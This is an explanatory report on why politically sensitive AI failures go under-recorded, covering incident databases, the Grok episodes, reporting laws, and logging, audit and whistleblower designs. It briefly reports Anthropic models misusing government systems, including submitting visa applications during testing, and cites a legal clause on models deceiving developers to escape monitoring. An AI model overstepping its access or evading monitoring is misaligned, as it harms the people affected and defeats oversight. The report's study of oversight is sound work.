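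The two monthly counts barely moved together, with a correlation of 0.12. For 54% of the months, the database had no incident at all, though the state had received at least one collision report in every month. Allowing for late news coverage did not help much. The best match, with a two-month delay, was a correlation of 0.20, which could have been chance. (The paper counts 85 months in this period, but there are only 74.)

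These figures show that a press-based count can be almost useless for spotting changes in how often something happens. They do not give a capture rate, because the database also includes incidents outside California, and some of the official reports may describe scrapes too minor to be news. Press coverage is probably an even worse guide to slanted answers, since crashes happen on public streets and most chatbot conversations are private.

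A rising count is just as hard to interpret. The OECD's count of incidents rose almost 50% between April and October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). The number in a database depends on three things:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × incidents per use × capture rate

If people used AI 50% more and nothing else changed, the incident count would rise by 50% even though AI had become no more dangerous. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, attributes part of the rise in its own count to greater press scrutiny.

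One change in that database may be evidence of political under-recording. Booth reports that incidents of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination decreased in 2025, even as the total rose. The US government turned against research on both subjects that year, so fewer people may have been willing to report or submit such cases. But models may also have improved, or journalists may have moved on to newer stories, such as chatbots encouraging delusions. The labels could also be wrong, because nobody has fully validated the language model that assigned them. Without an independent count of discriminatory outputs in 2024 and 2025, there is no good way to choose between these explanations.

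### The Grok episodes of 2025

People who think databases exaggerate political failures can cite Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said this happened because a change to Grok's system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. In July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages, and xAI apologized. In late December, an update let users create sexualized images of real women and minors. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot, and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation.

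These episodes received enormous press coverage, so political failures would look very common in a count of articles but not in a count of incidents, assuming editors combined the articles about each episode as usual. If each of the three episodes had 200 articles and one entry, the 600 articles would be equal to 11% of the 5,300 reports in the database in October 2025, while the three entries would be only 0.25% of its 1,200 incidents.

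The same record would be a huge undercount of harmful outputs. Booth cites an estimate that Grok was producing 6,700 sexualized images an hour, or about 160,000 a day. A database that counts the episode as one entry would treat it the same as a single fake video. The claim that sensitive failures are over-recorded therefore seems right when counting articles, doubtful when counting incidents and wrong when counting harmful outputs.

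Grok is also unusual because it posts many of its replies publicly on X, where anyone can take a screenshot, and its owner is one of the most politically prominent people in the world. If another company's model gave the same answer in a private conversation, a journalist might never see it. The Grok episodes suggest that databases record nearly all political failures that become scandals, but they don't show what share of quieter failures the databases record.

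Public records don't show whether xAI's testers had seen any of these problems before users did. The cause of the May episode became known only because xAI disclosed it. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out that databases usually lack sensitive internal information because companies share it voluntarily, if at all.

### What the law makes reportable

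Regulators could require reports of failures that never reach the press, but the main laws cover few political ones.

The EU's AI Act applies to a "serious incident", in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
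- serious harm to property or the environment.

California's SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". One is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, in specified ways such as helping to make a biological weapon. Two others are deaths or injuries that occur after someone steals or tampers with a model, or after its developer loses control of it. The last is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

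The table applies these definitions to some examples, assuming that the law covers the system involved.

| Failure | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool marks down Black applicants | Reportable if it breaks EU equality law | Not reportable |
| A chatbot criticizes one religion more fully than another | Probably not reportable | Not reportable |
| A chatbot's medical advice kills a patient | Reportable | Not reportable |
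| A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring | Reportable only if one of the listed harms follows | Reportable if it materially increases catastrophic risk |

A slanted answer is rarely a breach of fundamental rights in itself, because EU law does not generally require chatbots to be politically neutral. A bank's chatbot that refused loans to Muslims would be different. Even with the hiring tool, its maker has to decide whether the law was broken, and reporting the incident comes close to admitting that it was. The maker therefore has a reason to conclude that the tool was merely inaccurate.

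As the medical example shows, the American laws exclude many deaths as well as political bias, so the omission of political bias is poor evidence that lawmakers were avoiding a sensitive subject.

These laws also do not cover most of what testers find. The EU's definition requires actual harm, so a biased hiring tool that testers catch before release does not count as a serious incident. California's clause on deception excludes behavior that appears in an evaluation designed to produce it. A red-teaming exercise could find hundreds of political failures, none of which the developer would have to report as an incident.

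The duties begin at different times:

- In the EU, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce this a year later.
- For high-risk systems such as hiring tools, the original AI Act set a start date of August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, in the case of hiring tools until December 2027 at the latest. Reports are due within 2 days for disruption of infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for other incidents, including breaches of fundamental rights.
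- California's law has applied since January 2026. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives large developers 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

The Chinese and US governments each require reports of the kind of slant they object to. Wei and Heim note that companies in China have had to report "illegal content" from generative AI to the government since August 2023. Chinese law bans content that the authorities consider subversive, so a model's frank answer about Tiananmen Square could be a reportable failure, while an evasive answer would not be. The US civilian contract clause is milder, requiring federal suppliers to report changes that materially increase bias.

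### The case for narrow definitions

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping reporting rules would burden developers and could produce information that isn't very useful. He would limit reports to critical incidents involving specific capabilities. He also warned that reporting could expose companies to lawsuits, which would make a broad rule hard to pass.

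His point about usefulness is strong for political bias. A regulator that asked for every slanted answer would get millions of disputed cases. Each company would define slant differently, so the totals would depend more on how companies interpreted the rule than on their models.

There is also a free-speech argument against governments collecting reports of slanted answers. The reports would give a government a list of speech it dislikes and the names of the companies responsible. It could press those companies to favor its views, and developers who expected this might stop looking for political bias. China's rule shows that the danger is real, although a democratic government would face more legal limits.

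Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, supports starting narrowly for practical reasons. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he writes that he had hoped companies and governments would share incident data, but after eight years they largely have not. Companies worry that a written record of harm will help people sue them. Many do collect bug reports and user complaints, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". Governments face a hard political fight if they collect data that could make powerful companies liable.

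McGregor therefore recommends that governments begin with security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems, because they already have experience collecting such data and the politics are easier. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would go further by defining a wide range of incident types and creating a path to federal reporting. McGregor expects its terms and thresholds to be contentious.

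Starting with subjects everyone agrees on makes sense if the aim is to get a reporting system running. It also means official figures will include the least controversial failures first, and possibly only those.

Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national incident database, argues that reporting does not necessarily increase legal risk. Companies in court have to show that they acted reasonably, she says, and a record of learning from incidents would help them do so. She would require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and make reports of near misses and operational failures voluntary. Most slanted answers would fall into the voluntary group, so a company that feared the political consequences could choose not to report them.

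## Reporting designs that reduce under-recording

A politically sensitive failure can go unrecorded at any of six steps, so a design that fixes one step recovers only some of the missing records. In the invented example of two equally common problems, testers logged 583 neutral failures and 259 sensitive ones. If the developer opened a confidential channel and testers then raised 90% of the sensitive failures they judged reportable, instead of 60%, the log would contain 389 sensitive failures. That would close only 40% of the gap, and testers would still mislabel some failures and fail to recognize others as reportable.

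| Design | Steps it can help |
|---|---|
| Automatic logging | Noticed, kept |
| Compulsory fields with a code for "not known" | Correctly labelled |
| Severity rules fixed before testing | Judged reportable, correctly labelled |
| Matched prompts | Noticed |
| Second person's approval to delete or downgrade | Kept |
| Confidential reports to an outside body | Raised, passed outward |
| Safe harbour for outside testers | Noticed, passed outward |
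| Whistleblower protection | Raised, passed outward |
| Independent audit | Any step that leaves a trace in saved records |
| Publication duties set in advance | Passed outward |

No published experiment appears to have tested any of these designs on an AI developer's failure log, so most of the evidence comes from other fields.

### Saving outputs before anyone judges them

With automatic logging, the testing software saves every prompt and reply, along with the model version and the time, before the tester decides whether anything is wrong. If the tester then files a one-sided answer about religion under "tone", or files nothing, someone else can still find it in the log.

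The software can also make deletions visible by giving each record a fingerprint that depends on the previous one:

hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

H is a hash function, a calculation whose result, or fingerprint, changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the input. If somebody deletes record 500, the fingerprint of record 501 no longer matches. They could hide the deletion by recalculating all the later fingerprints, unless the developer gives an outsider a copy of the latest one every day.

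Hospital software has found harm that staff did not report, which suggests that automatic records can fill some gaps. Without a record of what its models did, a company would also struggle to find incidents months later. In late September 2026, Anthropic discovered past incidents in which its models had misused government and other systems. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that one model in testing had submitted 20 US visa applications in May and August.

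But a failure in a saved conversation stays unrecorded until someone finds it, either by reading the conversation or by writing software that searches for slant. Both methods require a definition of slant. Testers may also try awkward questions on personal accounts, where the testing software does not log them.

Company lawyers may object to keeping so much potential evidence. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports for a court case.

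A 2005 law gives American hospitals a partial solution by protecting the analyses they send to patient safety organizations from use in most court cases. Patients who sue can still obtain their own medical records. A similar law for AI could protect a tester's comments on a slanted answer while leaving the answer itself available to the courts.

### Forms and severity rules

Compulsory fields help only if the form distinguishes between kinds of missing information. British police can enter "not stated" for a suspect's ethnicity, which does not show whether the suspect refused to answer or the officer never asked.

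A form for reporting slanted answers could ask which side the answer favored, with separate codes for why a tester didn't name one. Suppose 40 of 100 tickets don't name a side. From the codes, the developer might learn that the tester had tried only one side in 25 cases, the raters disagreed in 10, and the tester preferred not to say in 5. More testing would deal with the 25, and clearer definitions might help with the 10. Only the last 5 suggest fear, though some frightened testers will choose a less revealing code. Busy testers will choose whichever code takes the least effort, so managers should check whether some teams or subjects have unusually many tickets that don't name a side.

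Severity rules are more useful if the developer writes them before anyone sees the results. For example, a rule might require testers to run 20 pairs of prompts and log the result if the model does a task for one side but refuses it for the other in at least three pairs. The same rule would apply to political parties, religions and football teams. A tester who follows it does not have to argue that the slant is important, and can tell a colleague who objects that the rule required the entry.

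Vague reporting rules make omissions easier. Wei and Heim describe American car makers that denied faults existed or affected safety when the road safety regulator had not clearly specified which defect documents they had to hand over. One company later recalled vehicles for the same faults. In another case, some states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and companies then did not report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. These companies had more to lose than an AI tester does, but a tester can also use a vague definition to leave a failure unreported.

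A fixed rule can still be unfair. If the people who write it think slant is trivial, they may set the threshold so high that no political failure meets it. Testers can also stop after two bad pairs unless the rule specifies the number of pairs.

Lowering the bar could flood the log with trivial reports. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm. A developer can deal with this by letting software store everything, asking engineers to read only the entries above the bar, and having someone read a random sample of the rest. If 5% of the low-severity entries deserved a higher rating, a sample of 60 would very probably include at least one of them:

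1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

### Matched prompts

When a tester asks about Islam, testing software could write the matching question about Christianity, run both many times and save the answers together. The tester would not have to type the more embarrassing question.

Take again the model that lectures the user in 30% of its answers about Islam and 10% of its answers about Christianity. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 95% confidence level, a tester needs about this many answers on each side:

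n = 7.84 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.3 − 0.1)² ≈ 59

Few people would run 118 prompts by hand to check a hunch, but software can do it easily. Anthropic's published test of 1,350 pairs shows that a developer can use matched prompts at scale, although that test was planned in advance and did not follow up chance findings.

Matched prompts work badly when one side of a dispute is wrong about the facts. A model should not write equally confident articles for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism. If the software flagged every such difference, testers would have to search for real bias among hundreds of correct answers. The developer could avoid some of this by using matched prompts mainly for requests that deserve equal treatment, such as campaign speeches, and by asking people from each side to approve the pairs in advance.

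A model that lectures everybody would look balanced if the log recorded only the difference in lecturing rates between political sides, so the log should also include the rate for each side.

### A second person's approval

A manager who can close tickets alone may accidentally lose the record of a political failure, for instance by merging it into an older ticket about something else. A two-person rule would require someone from another team to agree before anyone could delete, merge or downgrade a ticket. The software would record both names and the reason, and notify the tester, who could object.

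British inspectors sampled cancelled crime records and found that police had wrongly cancelled a fifth of them, so many valid records can be lost at this step. The inspectors also blamed many other recording errors on poor supervision, which suggests that adding a second person does little good unless that person checks the records.

Suppose a manager wrongly tries to close 20% of sensitive tickets. If the second person judges each case independently and is wrong 20% of the time, only 4% of tickets will disappear (0.2 × 0.2). But if the second person approves 80% of requests without reading them, the loss is 16.8%:

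0.2 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.168

The rule has to cover all subjects. If it applied only to tickets labelled "political bias", those tickets would be harder to close than others, and testers would have one more reason to use the label "tone" instead.

### Planting known failures

Even together, these designs may not show a developer how many failures its log is missing. To find out, the developer could plant some failures among the outputs waiting for review and count how many of them reviewers log.

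An organizer from outside the review team would choose 50 outputs with a politically sensitive failure, such as a slanted campaign speech, and 50 with a neutral one, such as an invented date. Real outputs from older models would probably look more natural than specially written ones. Independent raters would match the two groups for severity, and the organizer would mix them with thousands of ordinary outputs. A month later, the organizer would check whether the planted failures were in the log under the correct labels.

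Suppose reviewers logged 20 of the sensitive failures and 40 of the neutral ones. The 95% margin of error for each capture rate p is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

| Planted failures | Logged | Capture rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 sensitive | 20 | 40% | 26% to 54% |
| 50 neutral | 40 | 80% | 69% to 91% |

The gap between the rates is 40 percentage points, with a margin of

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 17.5 points

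The true gap is therefore probably between 22 and 58 points. Chance is very unlikely to explain all of it, but the developer can't tell whether the gap is moderate or very large. With only ten failures of each kind and the same capture rates, the range would run from almost no gap to nearly 80 points.

The margin also depends on each planted failure being a separate test, so it can be too narrow if reviewers' habits affect what they log. If five reviewers each saw ten of the sensitive failures and two logged none, the other three must have logged 20 of their 30, or 67%. The problem would then lie more with two reluctant or careless reviewers than with the team as a whole.

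Dividing the counts in the real log by the capture rates can help correct for under-recording. If the log contains 30 sensitive failures and 120 neutral ones, the corrected estimates are 75 and 150. This changes the ratio of sensitive to neutral failures from one to four to one to two. The estimate of 75 is rough, since the range for the capture rate allows anything from about 55 to 115. It also assumes that the real failures were as easy to spot as the planted ones.

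A gap doesn't prove that reviewers were afraid, because slanted speeches are also harder to define than wrong dates. To separate these two explanations, the developer could plant another 50 failures that are vague but politically harmless, and see whether reviewers log about 40% of those too.

The sensitive group should include failures that hurt each side, because the 20 logged failures might consist of 5 of the 25 that hurt one party and 15 of the 25 that hurt the other. The test also needs some harmless political outputs, because a reviewer who flags everything political would otherwise score 100%.

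Reviewers who know about the check may log every political answer that month, which would lead the developer to overestimate how complete its log usually is. They may also learn to recognize planted outputs by the style of an older model. Even if reviewers suspect nothing, planting too many failures can raise the capture rate, because people notice common things more easily than rare ones. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching images for a target missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did.

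A developer could plant a few failures every week for a year, telling reviewers that checks happen but not when. Airports do something similar by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images that screeners examine. Knowing about the checks may make reviewers more careful all year, which would make the measurement of under-recording less representative of normal practice but improve the log.

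Secretly testing how employees handle political material could also make them trust the company less. The developer should report results only by team and never use them to punish anyone. Otherwise, fear of the tests may worsen the under-recording they are meant to detect.

The check covers only the outputs that reach reviewers, so it can't reveal questions that testers never asked. It also shows little about how managers handle entries, unless the organizer leaves the planted ones in the log long enough to see which ones managers close. The organizer would then have to remove the rest before engineers started working on faults in an old model.

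### Confidential reports to an outside body

A tester may not trust the people who can read the company's log. In that case, an outside body could take the report, remove the tester's name, rerun the prompts and send the finding to the developer. American pilots report safety problems to NASA partly because NASA can't punish them.

Another reason to choose a body that is not a regulator, according to Wei and Heim, is that regulators may not want reports that make them look bad. They also note that few systems work both for learning from mistakes and for punishing them, because the threat of a fine discourages the reports that people could learn from. Companies and governments may therefore need a separate channel for each purpose.

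The aviation model has failed elsewhere. NASA also runs a confidential system for American railroads, but only 23 of 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. AI developers might be just as reluctant to join. Wei and Heim point out that AI companies compete fiercely and have almost no labor unions, which help run some of aviation's other reporting programs.

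Hiding who had reported would also be hard. Thousands of pilots could have made the same mistake on landing, but perhaps only four people have tested an unreleased model's answers about Gaza. The outside body could wait for reports from several teams before contacting the developer, though this would delay repairs. Fully anonymous reports would protect testers better, but nobody could ask the testers for missing details. Some people fear being identified even when they report anonymously, according to research that Wei and Heim cite.

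Some people could also use the channel to harm the developer, such as an employee with a grudge or a group that wants the model to look biased against its side. The outside body can protect the developer by accepting only reports that include the prompts, then rerunning those prompts along with the matching ones. A politically motivated report may still be correct, so the body should judge it by whether the failure happens again. The number of reports is a poor measure of bias, because an organized group could send 500 about one side in a week.

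### Safe harbour for outside testers

Outside testers can independently count a model's failures, but companies' terms of service often forbid the necessary tests. A researcher who breaks the terms may lose their account or face a lawsuit. Companies can reduce this risk by offering a safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish or sue people who report faults in good faith under set rules.

In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers promise not to sue good-faith testers or suspend their accounts. Their 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, called for standard flaw reports and for developers to run broad disclosure programs that protect participating researchers. It also proposed a way to share reports among companies, because a flaw in one model may affect others.

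Suppose a researcher finds that a model will write campaign speeches for only one party. Under a program that protects researchers who report such failures, they would send the developer the prompts and answers, avoid using other people's data, and wait for an agreed period before publishing. The developer would promise not to close the researcher's account or sue.

A promise that covers only "security research" would protect someone who tricks a model into explaining nerve gas, but perhaps not someone who documents a politically slanted speech. Software companies have made such promises to security researchers for years, and in 2022 the US Justice Department said it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. The companies' experience suggests that these promises can work, but it isn't evidence that outsiders would report political failures as readily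 as security flaws.

Even with a safe harbour, developers can decide after a test that the tester broke the rules. They can also suppress a finding if the tester has to keep it secret until the developer agrees to publish. A fixed publication date would prevent that. Attackers may claim to be researchers, so the rules also need limits, such as requiring testers to stop as soon as a test exposes personal data.

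Ordinary users can add to the number of recorded failures if reporting is easy. Wei and Heim cite a European poll in which 81% of consumers with a faulty product had told the shop or service provider, and only 10% had told a government agency. A button inside the chatbot would therefore probably collect more reports than a government website. These reports would overrepresent whatever annoys people, but testers could rerun the reported cases with matched prompts.

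### Whistleblower protection

A tester who believes the company is hiding failures may want to tell a regulator. Whistleblower laws protect such disclosures, but mostly about other subjects:

| Law or bill | What staff can report | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or breaches of the law | An anonymous internal channel and the right to sue over retaliation |
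| Illinois, SB 315 | Breaches of the law | An anonymous internal channel and a state hotline |
| New York, RAISE Act | No whistleblower rules | No protection |
| EU AI Act | Breaches of the act | A confidential channel to the EU's AI Office and protection from retaliation |
| Federal whistleblower bill | Security flaws, breaches of federal law and serious public dangers | Reinstatement and double back pay |

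California's rules cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which appears to leave out the contractors who do some red-teaming. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, employees who sue over retaliation can ask for a court order and their legal fees. Illinois's law does not allow private lawsuits.

Illinois requires large developers to give anonymous reporters monthly updates and directors a quarterly summary, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's SB 53 also requires an anonymous channel with updates on the same schedule, although the law firm presents the Illinois rule as an advance on California. The updates could help when testers stay silent because they think reporting is pointless, since they would at least learn what happened to their reports.

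The EU opened its online reporting channel in November 2025, and its general law against retaliation began to cover reports of AI Act breaches in August 2026. The EU's approach is broader than California's. For example, once the act's rules on hiring tools apply, an employee could report a company for ignoring them, but a chatbot's slanted answer about a political party would usually break no rule.

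US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and it went to a Senate committee. The bill would cover a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. A tester could try to argue that bias in a popular chatbot is such a danger, but few would want to risk their jobs on that argument.

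The False Claims Act, which protects employees who report fraud against the government, might help at federal suppliers. A supplier could arguably face a claim under the Act if its contract required it to report an increase in bias and it knowingly hid one, though no court appears to have tested this.

None of these laws requires anyone to check whether a company's log is complete. They help only after an employee notices that something is missing and decides to act. The punishment that workers in the 2003 interviews mentioned most was a reputation as a troublemaker, and whistleblower protection does little about that because courts cannot make colleagues trust someone.

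### What auditors will examine

An auditor could compare a random sample of saved test conversations with the log, much as British inspectors compared calls with crime records. The auditor could also run the planted-failure check without warning managers.

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers, starting in January 2028. Each year, the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and report whether the developer has substantially complied with the state's AI safety law, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the state. Failing to hold an audit carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the auditor must have access to all necessary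 materials.

The law deals with catastrophic risk, so auditors have no duty to look for unlogged political slant. They might examine whether a developer's controls would detect a critical safety incident, which the developer must report within 72 hours, and this would be a limited check on completeness. But Wilson Sonsini describes the audit as covering only the law's requirements for a safety framework. If that is right, auditors might not examine incident records at all.

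In December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised the White House that they would hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The companies also aim to have independent board committees review compliance by January 31, 2027.

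The auditors' job is "to monitor model safety", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The companies also promised controls to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. The published commitments do not mention the completeness of test logs. An auditor could still ask to check them, but the company could refuse.

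Auditors may under-report problems when the companies they audit choose and pay them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested an alternative in an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. Like the auditors hired by factories, an AI auditor who depends on the client for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, though political slant is much harder to measure than pollution.

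If the government chooses the auditor instead, politicians may influence the findings. The US testing center once called CAISI, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, shows how this could happen. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The center has also stopped publishing its research. Critics fear officials could change or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the center, which receives $10 million a year, more influence and money.

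A tester who wanted to report that a model favored the president's views would have good reason to hesitate before using a center that answers, even informally, to the White House. The story doesn't show that anyone has altered a finding. The same problem would arise under a president from the other party.

According to DLA Piper, some members of Congress have drafted a bill, the Great American AI Act, that would have the federal government license and oversee private auditors. Licensing could keep out incompetent firms, but the ability to withdraw licenses would give the government power over auditors who find bias in the government's favor.

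It might be safer to draw auditors by lot from a list both parties accept and pay them a fixed fee from a common fund. Several raters with different politics could read the same transcripts without seeing the company's labels. Publishing each rater's results separately would show where they disagreed, so readers would not have to trust that any one rater was neutral.

### Deciding in advance what to publish

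Developers usually decide what to publish after they have seen the results. A publication duty would require them to announce, before testing, which subjects they will test, how they will score the answers and when they will publish the results. If a developer announced a test on immigration and later published nothing about it, anyone could see that the results were missing.

Evidence from medicine suggests that choosing a measure in advance reduces selective reporting. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large heart-treatment trials funded by a US government institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main measure of success in advance, only 2 of 25 did. The most likely explanation is that researchers could no longer pick whichever result looked best, though the treatments may also have changed.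 For an AI developer, the equivalent would be choosing a test of political bias before knowing which one makes its model look best.

Companies can plan less for a reporting duty that officials announce after something has gone wrong. After Anthropic disclosed its models' misuse of government and other systems in October 2026, the White House's AI task force said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and called this "not optional". But the statement, which Curi and colleagues published in full, doesn't define an incident or set a penalty. Read literally, it could cover every slanted answer, but its context is security and crime, so a company that wants to keep a political failure quiet can easily read it as covering only those.

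Government testers should also be required to publish their evaluations. In August 2026, Congress began asking why the US testing center had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, according to the Associated Press. If the center had committed to publishing every evaluation within, say, 90 days, people would have known much sooner that it had stopped.

Advance commitments don't stop a developer from choosing easy topics. An outside panel could add others, and the developer could publish its reasons for refusing any of them. The exact prompts would still need to be secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass.

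Publishing testers' notes could make testers less candid. Someone who expects to see an entry in a newspaper might write "inconsistent length" instead of "bias against Christians". Developers could keep the notes private and publish the number of failures in each category, the share of planted failures that were recorded, and a few rerun examples. Even a count may identify a tester if only one person tests answers about religion. Combining small categories would protect that person, but if the developer merged religion with "tone", readers could no longer tell whether failures about religion were missing.
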